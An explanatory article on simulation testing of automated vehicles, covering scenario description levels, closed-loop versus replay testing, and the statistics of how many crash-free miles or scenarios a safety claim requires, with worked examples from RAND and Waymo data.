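# Large-scale simulation testing of automated vehicles and the safety claims it can support

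## What a simulated driving test is and why developers run so many

Simulation testing of automated vehicles means running their driving software in a computer model of traffic and recording what it does. Developers test an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather for which the developer designed the system, are its operational design domain (ODD). A motorway system for dry weather and a robotaxi service in San Francisco have different ODDs. Developers run thousands of these tests at a time, and the larger companies publish totals in the billions of simulated miles. Developers use the tests to find faults to repair and to estimate how often the vehicle will crash, but a set of tests that serves one aim well can be close to useless for the other.

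In a cut-in, another car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the automated vehicle, which has to brake or otherwise make room. It is a convenient example because nearly everyone who tests an ADS includes it.

### Writing the test down

Engineers describe the same cut-in at different levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels (functional, logical and concrete), since experts discussing hazards need ordinary language and a computer needs numbers. Later researchers added a fourth, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. With invented but plausible values, the cut-in looks like this:

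| Level | The cut-in at that level |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a car in the left lane moves in front of the automated vehicle. |
| Abstract | Car B starts in the lane to the left of the ADS vehicle. At some later moment it is in the same lane and ahead. |
| Logical | ADS speed 80–130 km/h; gap 5–50 m; car B slower by 0–60 km/h; lane change lasting 2–6 s. |
| Concrete | ADS speed 100 km/h; gap 20 m; car B slower by 30 km/h; lane change lasting 4 s. |

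Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, describe an abstract scenario as a formal, machine-readable statement of the relations that must hold, which leaves a program free to find any traffic that satisfies them. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) represents a logical scenario as a set of pairs (ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ]), each a parameter and its allowed range. A concrete scenario picks one value xᵢ from each range. For Menzel and colleagues, a logical scenario can also specify how probable the values are and what conditions link them.

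A simulator can run only concrete scenarios. Since a gap can take any value between 5 and 50 metres, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. Testing just ten values for each of the four parameters above takes 10,000 tests, and with eight parameters it takes 100 million. The cut-in is also only one scenario among many. The international standard ISO 34502 lists 24 critical traffic scenarios for motorways alone.

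### Running it

Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, ran a cut-in from beginning to end. They took it from highD, a set of vehicle tracks that researchers recorded by drone over German motorways, and converted it to OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for scenarios. CarMaker, a commercial simulator with a detailed model of how a car moves, ran the scenario. The driving software was Baidu's Apollo. CarMaker sent Apollo a start position, a destination and a desired speed, and from then on the two programs exchanged messages in a loop:

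1. CarMaker sends the vehicle's own position, orientation and speed, together with a list of surrounding objects and their positions, velocities and sizes.
2. Apollo plans a path and returns steering, throttle, brake and gear commands.
3. CarMaker computes how the car moves under those commands, moves the other traffic, and sends the new state.

The object list was exact because it came directly from the simulator's records. The test therefore covered planning and control but not recognising a car in a camera image. Other simulators also generate the camera images and laser returns, which takes more computing power.

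In the drone recording, the gap was 7 metres when the other car began to cut in. In the simulated run it was about 36 metres, so Apollo faced a much easier cut-in than the one the scenario was based on. Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo detecting the other car and slowing down. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the gap was already 36 metres when the cut-in began, 49 seconds into the run. Presumably Apollo had been driving differently from the human in the recording before then.

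This can happen in any test where the software drives. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of concrete scenarios from the same drone recordings, notes that even a concrete scenario leaves the outcome open, because nobody has specified what the ADS will do. Neurohr and colleagues accordingly use separate terms for the concrete scenario as specified before the run ("attribute-level") and as it turned out afterwards ("trajectory-level"). To get the 7-metre version, a tester can trigger the lane change when the gap reaches 7 metres instead of at a fixed time. Counting only the specifications may overstate how many hard situations the software has faced.

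### Scoring it

The run records positions and speeds, which the tester then checks for failures. In safety statistics, a failure is any event the tester chooses to count, such as a crash or a near miss. A common measure for near misses is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In the concrete cut-in above, the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.4 seconds.

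The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a pass mark built on this measure. Under its 2022 text, a fully automated vehicle must avoid the collision if, when the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane, the time to collision exceeds

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's maximum braking (6 m/s²), ρ the delay before emergency braking starts (0.1 s) and τ the time to reach full braking (0.3 s). At a closing speed of 30 km/h the threshold is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under 8 metres. A vehicle that crashes in the 20-metre test therefore fails, but the rule doesn't require it to avoid a crash when the gap is 7 metres. For a shuttle with standing passengers the regulation assumes gentler braking, which doubles the threshold at the same closing speed to 1.9 seconds. The requirement to avoid a crash applies only if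 the other vehicle was visible at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

Cut-ins are a fairly easy case for this kind of rule, but for much of driving, nobody has written down the required behaviour in enough detail to turn it into a formula.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

The Graz test was a closed-loop simulation, meaning that the software's actions changed what happened next. Open-loop replay, which takes fewer resources, gives the software a fixed recording that its decisions can't change. If the software decides to brake a second too late for the cut-in, the next frame still shows the gap that the human driver kept. The scorer can only measure how far the planned path lies from the path the human took.

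The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why the two methods disagree. Replay tests the software only in situations that a competent driver got into, not in those that the software's own mistakes would create. It can also mark down a good alternative, such as changing lanes where the human braked. Closed-loop scores, however, depend on the details of the simulator and on chance. The survey treats replay scores as useful proxy evidence but no substitute for interaction. That seems right for a manoeuvre like the cut-in, where the interaction is most of the problem.

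The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) uses a halfway arrangement in which the ADS drives freely while everyone else follows recorded tracks. The traffic stays realistic until the ADS does something the original driver did not. If it brakes harder for the cut-in, the recorded car behind does not react.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how the choice of simulated traffic affects collision counts. They ran four driving programs through 656 pairs of episodes, once with recorded traffic and once with reactive traffic, which brakes for obstacles. Collisions that were not the tested vehicle's fault fell from 195 with recorded traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were recorded cars hitting the tested vehicle from behind. Collisions that were its own fault went from 113 to 139, a difference within the statistical noise. Most of the collisions in a raw count from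 recorded traffic would therefore have been artefacts of the method. Li and colleagues did not test whether the reactive traffic behaves like real drivers, so its counts are not a reliable benchmark either.

### Miles as a random sequence of scenarios

The ODD determines which cut-ins can happen, and the operational distribution gives how often each scenario occurs when the vehicle drives in its ODD. For example, there might be many cut-ins at 40 metres and very few at 7.

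Testers can collect scenarios in two ways. In mile-based testing, they let the vehicle drive on real or simulated roads and count failures per mile. In scenario-based testing, they choose the situations. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, connect the two by treating driven miles as a sequence of concrete scenarios, so that mile-based testing becomes scenario-based testing with randomly selected scenarios. An hour on the motorway might consist of a stretch behind a lorry, a cut-in at 45 metres, some roadworks and another cut-in at 30 metres, each drawn from the operational distribution.

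The quantity of interest becomes the probability of failure per scenario, the chance of a failure in a scenario drawn at random from that distribution:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where Op(x) is how often scenario x occurs and I(x) is 1 if the ADS fails in it and 0 if not. In words, add up the frequencies of all the scenarios in which the vehicle fails. The picture is a simplification. Real scenarios overlap, and a wet Friday evening produces bad cut-ins in clusters, so the draws are not fully independent. The distribution also shifts as roads and traffic change.

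Simulated miles can come from either method. *Simulation City*, the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its simulator, contrasts short, targeted segments, such as one unprotected left turn, with whole synthetic trips. It also explains how the company draws other drivers' behaviour from a real-world distribution. In its example, a tailgater at a junction brakes in time in most random draws, and the company wants those runs as well as the ones in which a distracted driver does not. A simulated mile can therefore be uneventful cruising or the approach to a staged near miss, and readers cannot tell which from the total alone.

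### Finding faults and estimating a rate

According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), the car industry's definition of testing includes the aims "to detect anomalies" and "to create confidence" in an item's behaviour. Software engineers often call testing for the first aim debug testing and testing for the second acceptance testing.

Finding faults and estimating the crash rate on the road require different samples of scenarios, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose cut-ins with a gap under 10 metres make up one in 1,000 of the scenarios a vehicle meets, and the ADS crashes in 2% of these cut-ins and in no other scenario. An engineer looking for faults runs 1,000 close cut-ins and gets about 20 crashes to study. The crash rate on the road is far lower than 2%, at 0.001 × 0.02, or one crash in 50,000 scenarios. A colleague who wants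 to estimate that rate draws 1,000 scenarios at random. This sample is representative of the road, but it contains only about one close cut-in and has a 98% chance of producing no crashes for the engineer to study.

Fixing many faults is weak evidence that a vehicle has become safer. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, where over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing trouble on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could fix hundreds of such faults and barely reduce the failure rate.

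Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario-based testing is roughly suited to finding faults and mile-based testing to estimating rates, but they show that there are exceptions. Their model has a single fault, which the developer repairs perfectly once a test exposes it. Suppose the fault makes the ADS fail in 1% of cut-ins. A tester who splits 10,000 runs equally among 100 logical scenarios gives cut-ins 100 runs, and the chance that all of them miss the fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. If cut-ins make up 5% of real driving, 10,000 random draws from real driving would include around 500 of them and would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. If cut-ins make up only 0.1%, the random draws would include about ten and would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

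So splitting effort evenly works better for rare situations and worse for common ones. The model understates the value of scenario-based testing in one respect, because it assumes that the cut-ins a tester picks are no harder than those that occur naturally, when testers usually aim to pick harder ones. Deliberately chosen tests can still support an estimate of the road rate if the tester knows how often each situation occurs and weights the results accordingly.

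### Why road testing was not enough

For driver-assistance features, manufacturers could make their safety case by driving many kilometres on test tracks and public roads. Menzel and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this was no longer economically acceptable for higher levels of automation. Serious crashes are so rare per kilometre that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance without one before that is good evidence of safety. Software also changes constantly during development, and Simon Burton, a safety director at the supplier Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that every change to the driving function or its environment restarts the count of kilometres driven.

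The cut-in also illustrates Burton's other complaints about road tests. Engineers cannot arrange a 7-metre cut-in in heavy rain on a public motorway, and it would be reckless to try. If one happens and the ADS handles it badly, they may be unable to tell what state the system was in, and they cannot recreate the same moment to test a fix. In simulation they can do all of this, overnight and on many machines. Waymo also uses simulation to prepare for cities where it has not yet driven and to work out how its software would have handled real fatal crashes.

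Simulation has not removed the need for road testing. Burton expected simulation to be best at rare or dangerous cases, and real driving to be better at exposing frequent problems and those that arise only when all the components work together. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that their virtual tools must meet credibility criteria. Road tests can also supply scenarios for simulation. When another vehicle unexpectedly cuts in front of a test vehicle, engineers can recreate the event in simulation, vary the gap, speeds and weather, and keep the variations to test later versions of the software.

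## How many miles or scenarios a safety claim requires

The distance a fleet must drive depends on the safety claim its developer wants to make. "Safer than a human driver" is too vague to calculate a distance from, because it could refer to deaths or scratched bumpers, and the comparison could be with drunk drivers at night or careful drivers in new cars.

### Writing the claim

A testable claim specifies the event to count, the unit of exposure, the benchmark rate, the confidence level and the ODD. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gets partway there with a question about US automated vehicles: how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on public roads in a calendar year? That is enough for watching a trend, but a safety claim also needs a rate to beat and a standard of proof. The figures that Waymo publishes for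 Phoenix are detailed enough to build a complete one:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A crash that seriously injures or kills anyone, whoever was at fault |
| Unit of exposure | A mile driven with no human driver |
| Benchmark | 0.10 per million miles, the rate for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| ODD | Phoenix streets, excluding freeways |

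The San Francisco benchmark is 0.39, nearly four times as high, so proving the equivalent claim there would take about a quarter of the distance. Such a claim also requires knowing how many miles the fleet has driven. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily but other companies do not, so researchers cannot calculate meaningful crash rates for those companies.

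### Driving without a failure

Most discussions of the required distance go back to a 2016 study from the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the most favourable case, a fleet that never fails. Their model assumes that every mile carries the same chance p of a failure and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process. The calculation is short:

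1. The chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is at most p, the fleet must drive far enough that a vehicle with rate p would have had at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record. That means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.
3. The smallest n that satisfies this is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

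When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −2.996, so n is about 3/p.

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have a death rate no higher than this would take about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to reach that total. The required distance is 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which they say the car industry sometimes uses for components, and about 420 million at 99%.

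Rain, rush hours and software updates all violate the model's assumptions to some extent. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, consider the model an acceptable approximation in many practical situations, but would not expect it to hold while the developer keeps changing the software.

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true fatality rate were above the bound, the chance of a test with no deaths would be at most 5%. If twenty developers each tested a vehicle exactly as deadly as the average human driver, about one would pass by luck. A 95% confidence level is not the same as a 95% probability that the vehicle is safe. Estimating that probability requires a judgement about the vehicle before the test, and depending on that judgement, the required distance can be shorter or longer than 275 million miles.

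A vehicle that is safer than human drivers can also fail this test. One with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of passing with none. One with a tenth of the human death rate would still fail about a quarter of the time.

### Allowing for a few failures

A tester can plan for some failures by using the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when there are very many miles and each has the same tiny chance of a failure. If the expected number is μ, the chance of seeing k or fewer is

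e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!)

Setting this to 5% and solving for μ shows how many failures a vehicle at the benchmark rate should have had by then. Dividing by the benchmark rate turns that number into miles:

| Failures seen | Failures expected at the benchmark rate | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
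| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

The tester has to pick a row before starting. Suppose a developer plans on no deaths, records one, and then continues to 435 million miles under the next row. This gives a vehicle no better than the benchmark two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a fatal crash would force a redesign, and the miles driven before it might then no longer count.

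Waymo had driven 92.1 million miles in Phoenix without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its published percentages imply one crash with serious or fatal injuries, where the benchmark predicts nine or ten. With one crash, the upper bound on the expected number is 4.74, or 0.051 per million miles. The claim in the first table therefore holds if several years of changing software can be treated as a single vehicle. The observed count is about 90% below the benchmark, but one crash is too few to establish a reduction of more than about half.

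Waymo had no such crash in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but that distance is too short to support the claim. At the local benchmark of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have averaged 1.9 crashes over the same distance and had a 15% chance of none. The fleet needs 13.6 million miles without such a crash to make the claim. Waymo (2026) had earlier reported statistically significant results for Atlanta after 5.4 million miles, but those were for airbag deployments and injuries of any severity, which are far more common.

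### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

Kalra and Paddock next dropped the assumption of perfect driving and asked how far a fleet must go to measure its failure rate to within 20%. If it has x failures in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is about √x and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side. As a fraction of the count, that is 1.96/√x. For a precision of 20%:

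1.96/√x = 0.2, so x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96

Estimating a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. That would take a hypothetical fleet of 100 vehicles, driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour, about 400 years. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take four times as long.

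Proving that an ADS beats human drivers requires a comparison. Let H be the human rate and suppose the ADS is truly better by a fraction A, so that its rate is λ = (1 − A)H. After n miles, the upper confidence limit on its rate will typically be λ + 1.645√(λ/n). The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an error in the vehicle's favour matters here. Requiring this limit to fall below H gives

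n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

An ADS that improved by 20% on the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would have a rate (λ) of 0.872, and demonstrating that improvement would require about 5 billion miles (n). Over that distance, the ADS would average 43 deaths and human drivers 54.

About half the time, though, the ADS will have more deaths than its average, and the test will miss the improvement. The test therefore has 50% power, meaning a 50% chance of detecting a difference that exists. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 in the formula with 1.645 + 0.842. The distance rises to 11.3 billion miles, over which the ADS would be expected to have about 99 deaths and human drivers 124. If the ADS is only 5% better, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

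They mention that a regulator might want proof only that the vehicle is not much worse than human drivers. If "much worse" means 20% worse and the vehicle is in fact 20% better, the same formula gives about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the distance required for the stronger claim.

The formulas for precision and improvement approximate the Poisson distribution with a normal curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. Their 20% examples meet this condition, but their charts extend to improvements of 90%, where the approximation is very inaccurate. For an 80% improvement with 80% power, the formula gives 177 million miles, but even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. A test planned with exact Poisson probabilities would run 578 million miles and allow up to two deaths, and a vehicle with an 80% improvement would have an 87% chance of passing.

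Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticised RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal curve when crash counts are low. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young concluded that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need only millions of miles, but that Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its human drivers have so few fatal crashes. The criticism is fair, but the lower mileages probably result more from assuming a vehicle with almost no fatal crashes than from the exact method, which increases the required mileage in the example above.

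### Choosing the event and the benchmark

Each of these answers is a fixed number of events divided by a rate, so the calculation is easy to repeat for other events. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) has its latest figures for injuries and police-reported crashes. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones.

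| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no failures, 95% confidence | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.10 | 272 million | 8.7 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Injury | 74 | 4.0 million | 130 million | 167 million |
| Police-reported crash | 188 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 66 million |
| Any crash | 398 | 0.75 million | 24 million | 31 million |

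Measuring crashes of any kind instead of deaths cuts the required distance by a factor of about 360. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* roughly estimates that all automated vehicles in the United States had driven a total of 300 million miles by the end of 2025. With no deaths over that distance, it would have been just enough for the shortest of the three tests in the top row.

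In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gave a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of the year, which would raise the required distance from 272 million miles to 294 million. But the full-year rate is the better benchmark, because the first half of the year is usually safer than the second. Kalra and Paddock warned that human performance could change and that better vehicle designs could keep lowering the death rate. Instead, the rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and then returned to almost exactly the rate they had used.

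Location makes a bigger difference to the required mileage. Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and Arizona had 1.50, so the required distance without a death is 526 million miles in Massachusetts and 200 million in Arizona.

The 275-million-mile figure is also based on a mismatched comparison. It is derived from deaths divided by the miles of all vehicles, but a test fleet's record includes every crash involving one of its own vehicles, and a crash often involves several vehicles. In 2024, 55,620 vehicles were in 36,297 fatal crashes, according to NHTSA data reproduced by the National Safety Council. A human-driven vehicle is therefore in a fatal crash 1.69 times per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate with 177 million miles free of fatal crashes. Holding the fleet to 1.10, the number of fatal crashes per 100 million vehicle miles,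 requires it to be about a third better than the average driver. For police-reported crashes, the comparable benchmark is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, rather than 1.9 crashes. Waymo's benchmarks are also based on crashed vehicles.

A stricter comparison might leave out old cars. The safety engineer Koopman notes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars like Waymo's do much better than the average American vehicle, which is 12 years old. Leaving out older cars made little difference in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. Bodily-injury claims were 92% below those of all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those of the latest models.

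The events that accumulate fastest are the hardest to compare with human driving. NHTSA counts every fatal crash, but its injury and crash totals are estimates, and many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Automated-vehicle companies must report any contact that causes damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), most of them at Waymo, compared the company's early record with human drivers' and found clear reductions in police-reported and injury crashes. They could not reach a conclusion about crashes with any damage, because they had no human benchmark that counted the same thing.

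### Whether common crashes can stand in for deaths

Some critics of the RAND calculation say that deaths are the wrong measure. They argue that a car much better than human drivers at avoiding injuries is probably also better at avoiding deaths, and that evidence about injuries is available after a few million miles. In their view, waiting for billions of miles means ignoring most of the fleet's evidence while human drivers continue to cause deaths.

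Waymo's record gives this argument some support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, police-reported crashes were 55% below the human benchmark and injury crashes were 80% below. By June 2026, after 271.3 million miles, injury crashes were 82% below the benchmark and crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% below. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark, but even the upper bound for a count of three, 7.75, would be an 87% reduction. An analyst who had only the police-reported crashes would have underestimated the benefit. The size of the reduction still depends on which crashes are counted. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million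 miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The link between minor and fatal crashes comes from human driving and may not hold for an ADS. Human drivers have one fatal crash for about every 170 that the police record, and 30% of US road deaths in 2024 were in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver. An ADS doesn't drink, so the deaths it causes will happen for other reasons. Waymo's improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but those in which one vehicle hits another from behind are down only 48%.

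Suppose an ADS has 80% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers but also has a rare fault, perhaps in recognising an overturned lorry, that causes a fatal crash once in 50 million miles. That fault alone would cause 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.69. Over 10 million miles, the fleet would have about 7 police-reported crashes where human drivers would have 33, which would be overwhelming evidence that it crashes less often. There would also be an 82% chance that the fault killed no one over that distance.

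The problem is worse with proxies that aren't crashes. Developers testing with a human safety driver often report disengagements, the times when the driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat these as a measure of safety. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. A company judged by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce those instead of crashes.

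Serious-injury crashes seem a sensible compromise between deaths and minor crashes. They share many causes with fatal crashes, and at Waymo's average benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a developer with no such crashes needs only 14 million miles to show that its rate is lower. A developer that reports only minor crashes has shown much less about deaths, however many miles its data cover.

### When the miles are simulated

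Simulation makes the required distances look manageable. At 25 miles per hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, which 10,000 simulators running in real time would complete in 46 days. The developer can also keep the software unchanged throughout the test, so the assumption of a constant failure rate is easier to defend than in road testing.

The formula doesn't change, but p is now the chance of a failure per simulated mile, given the simulator's traffic, roads and sensor models. A billion simulated miles without a death show with 95% confidence that the rate in the simulator is below 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles. If no simulated pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, those miles provide no evidence about how the vehicle responds to real pedestrians who do. The difference between the simulated rate and the real one is simulator bias, and simulating another billion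 miles does not reduce it.

A safety claim requires as much care in choosing the benchmark as in setting the mileage. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator, reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles in about 6,000 test episodes of the open-source driving software Autoware Universe. It puts this at about 2,000 times the rate for human drivers, which it gives as 1.86 crashes per million miles. The human figure is close to NHTSA's rate for police-reported crashes, while the simulator presumably counts lighter contacts too. The software also received perfect information about its surroundings, which should have made driving easier than on a real road. A crash rate that high may well reveal real weaknesses in the software. But the ratio to human drivers would be meaningful only if people driving in the same simulated traffic crashed about as often as they do in real traffic.

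### Scenarios instead of miles

If the tester draws concrete scenarios at random from the operational distribution, the formula also applies with p as the probability of failure per scenario. Showing with 95% confidence that the ADS fails in at most 1 scenario in 100 takes 299 runs without a failure. For 1 in 10,000 it takes about 30,000 runs, and for 1 in a million about 3 million.

Comparing such a result with human drivers requires knowing how many scenarios there are in a mile. If there are two, a million random scenarios without a crash put the crash rate at no more than 3 per million scenarios, or 6 per million miles. Human-driven vehicles are in 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a million crash-free scenarios would not show that the ADS does as well. For deaths, the 272 million miles equal about 545 million scenarios. If the scenarios were half as long, a developer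 would have to run twice as many, which is one reason a total number of scenarios means little without their length.

Knowing which scenarios are dangerous can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In the earlier hypothetical example, close cut-ins made up one scenario in 1,000 and the ADS crashed in 2% of them, or one scenario in 50,000 overall. To show that a repaired version does no worse, a tester drawing scenarios at random needs about 150,000 runs without a crash. A tester who runs only close cut-ins needs 149 crash-free runs to show that the ADS crashes in at most 2% of them. This smaller number is enough only if the ADS has no other way to crash and the estimated frequency of close cut-ins is right. If they are one scenario in 200, the same 149 runs show only that the ADS crashes in at most one scenario in 10,000.

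## Choosing scenarios and weighting them by how often they occur

Turning the results of chosen scenarios into a crash rate requires knowing how often each kind of scenario occurs on the road. Few sources of scenarios include that information, and all of them overrepresent some kinds and underrepresent others.

### Where scenarios come from

| Source | Contains too much | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | Uneventful driving | Rare events, and situations that only an ADS would get into |
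| Reconstructed crashes | Situations that human drivers handle badly | Situations that are easy for people and hard for an ADS |
| Expert lists | Hazards that people already know about | Surprises |
| Parameter sweeps, which run every combination on a grid | Combinations that hardly ever occur | Anything that nobody made a parameter |
| Search programs and generative models | Unavoidable crashes and near-duplicates | Ordinary driving |

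Recorded driving is the best evidence of frequency, but it contains few crashes. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a study of everyday driving in the United States, recorded 33 million miles. Qian, Xu and colleagues had only 90 crashes from it to work with in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (2026). Recordings from automated fleets are biased toward safe environments. Feng Guo, who worked on the same study, points out in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* that companies choose such environments for their first deployments.

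Pooling several databases fills some of the gaps. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European project, SUNRISE, that lets testers search many scenario databases through one interface. A related project, SYNERGIES, is still developing measures of how representative the scenarios are. Measuring this is probably harder than pooling the databases, because ten cut-ins in a crash database imply a very different rate from ten cut-ins in a sample of commuting.

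Waymo curates a set of hazardous situations and compares its software's performance in them with that of a reference model of a driver. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company groups the situations and picks representative examples, because testing every combination, including vehicle colours, would make the set excessively large. The set can miss situations where the software crashes but the reference model would easily avoid a collision. Waymo relies on other methods, including simulated deployments, to find these failures.

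Programs that generate scenarios tend to produce crashes that the ADS could not have prevented. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from earlier research. One method placed other vehicles at random and kept them at constant speed, and those vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 of the resulting crashes. Other vehicles were also at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes that a program called AV-Fuzzer produced. Programs can also produce nearly the same crash many times. DoppelTest produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that had no bearing on how the ADS should drive.

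### A search that started from real crashes

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) combined crash reconstruction, a parameter sweep and a search program. Zhou started with 143 crashes in China between two passenger cars. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, so Zhou built one logical scenario in which the ADS follows a car that slows down on a straight, dry, six-lane road in clear daylight.

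Zhou aimed to use the most common value of each characteristic, although four-lane roads were more common than six-lane ones. Common values may also rarely occur together. If the characteristics were independent, only about five of the 143 crashes would have had all the chosen values.

The scenario has four parameters: the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the leading car's deceleration. Zhou took their ranges from the reconstructed crashes, after discarding outliers, and divided them into steps, which gave 60,480 concrete scenarios. Baidu's Apollo software drove the following car. The search went roughly as follows:

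1. Run a concrete scenario and record the shortest time to collision.
2. Change one of the parameters by a random amount.
3. Run one of the nearest scenarios not yet tested.
4. If it is more dangerous, continue from there. If it is less dangerous, sometimes continue from there anyway, so that the search does not get stuck around one group of crashes.

Zhou gave this search and three alternatives 11,000 runs each. The new search produced a crash in 23.0% of its runs, compared with 13.5% for a genetic algorithm and 4.4% for random testing. Zhou also reports that the new search found 96.8% of the crash scenarios found by any of the four methods, while random testing found 25.1%.

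These percentages are inconsistent. The figures for random testing imply a total of about 1,920 crash scenarios and those for the new search imply about 2,620, though both should give the same total. The search was probably much better than random testing at finding crashes, but I would not rely on the exact margin.

In the abstract, 84% "coverage of safety-critical scenarios" means that the time to collision fell to two seconds or less in 84% of the new search's runs.

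None of these numbers is an on-road crash rate, because even the random tests sampled the grid evenly and so gave rare combinations as much weight as common ones. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes searches that avoid this problem by taking frequencies from recorded driving and looking for scenarios that are both common and hazardous.

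### Combining the results into one rate

Suppose a tester divides driving into classes that do not overlap and together make up the whole ODD. The probability of failure per scenario is then

θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ

where Opᵢ is the share of driving in class i and θᵢ is the chance of a failure in a scenario drawn at random from that class. Testers often run the harder cases within a class more than their share. They then have to correct for this by importance sampling, or θᵢ will come out too high.

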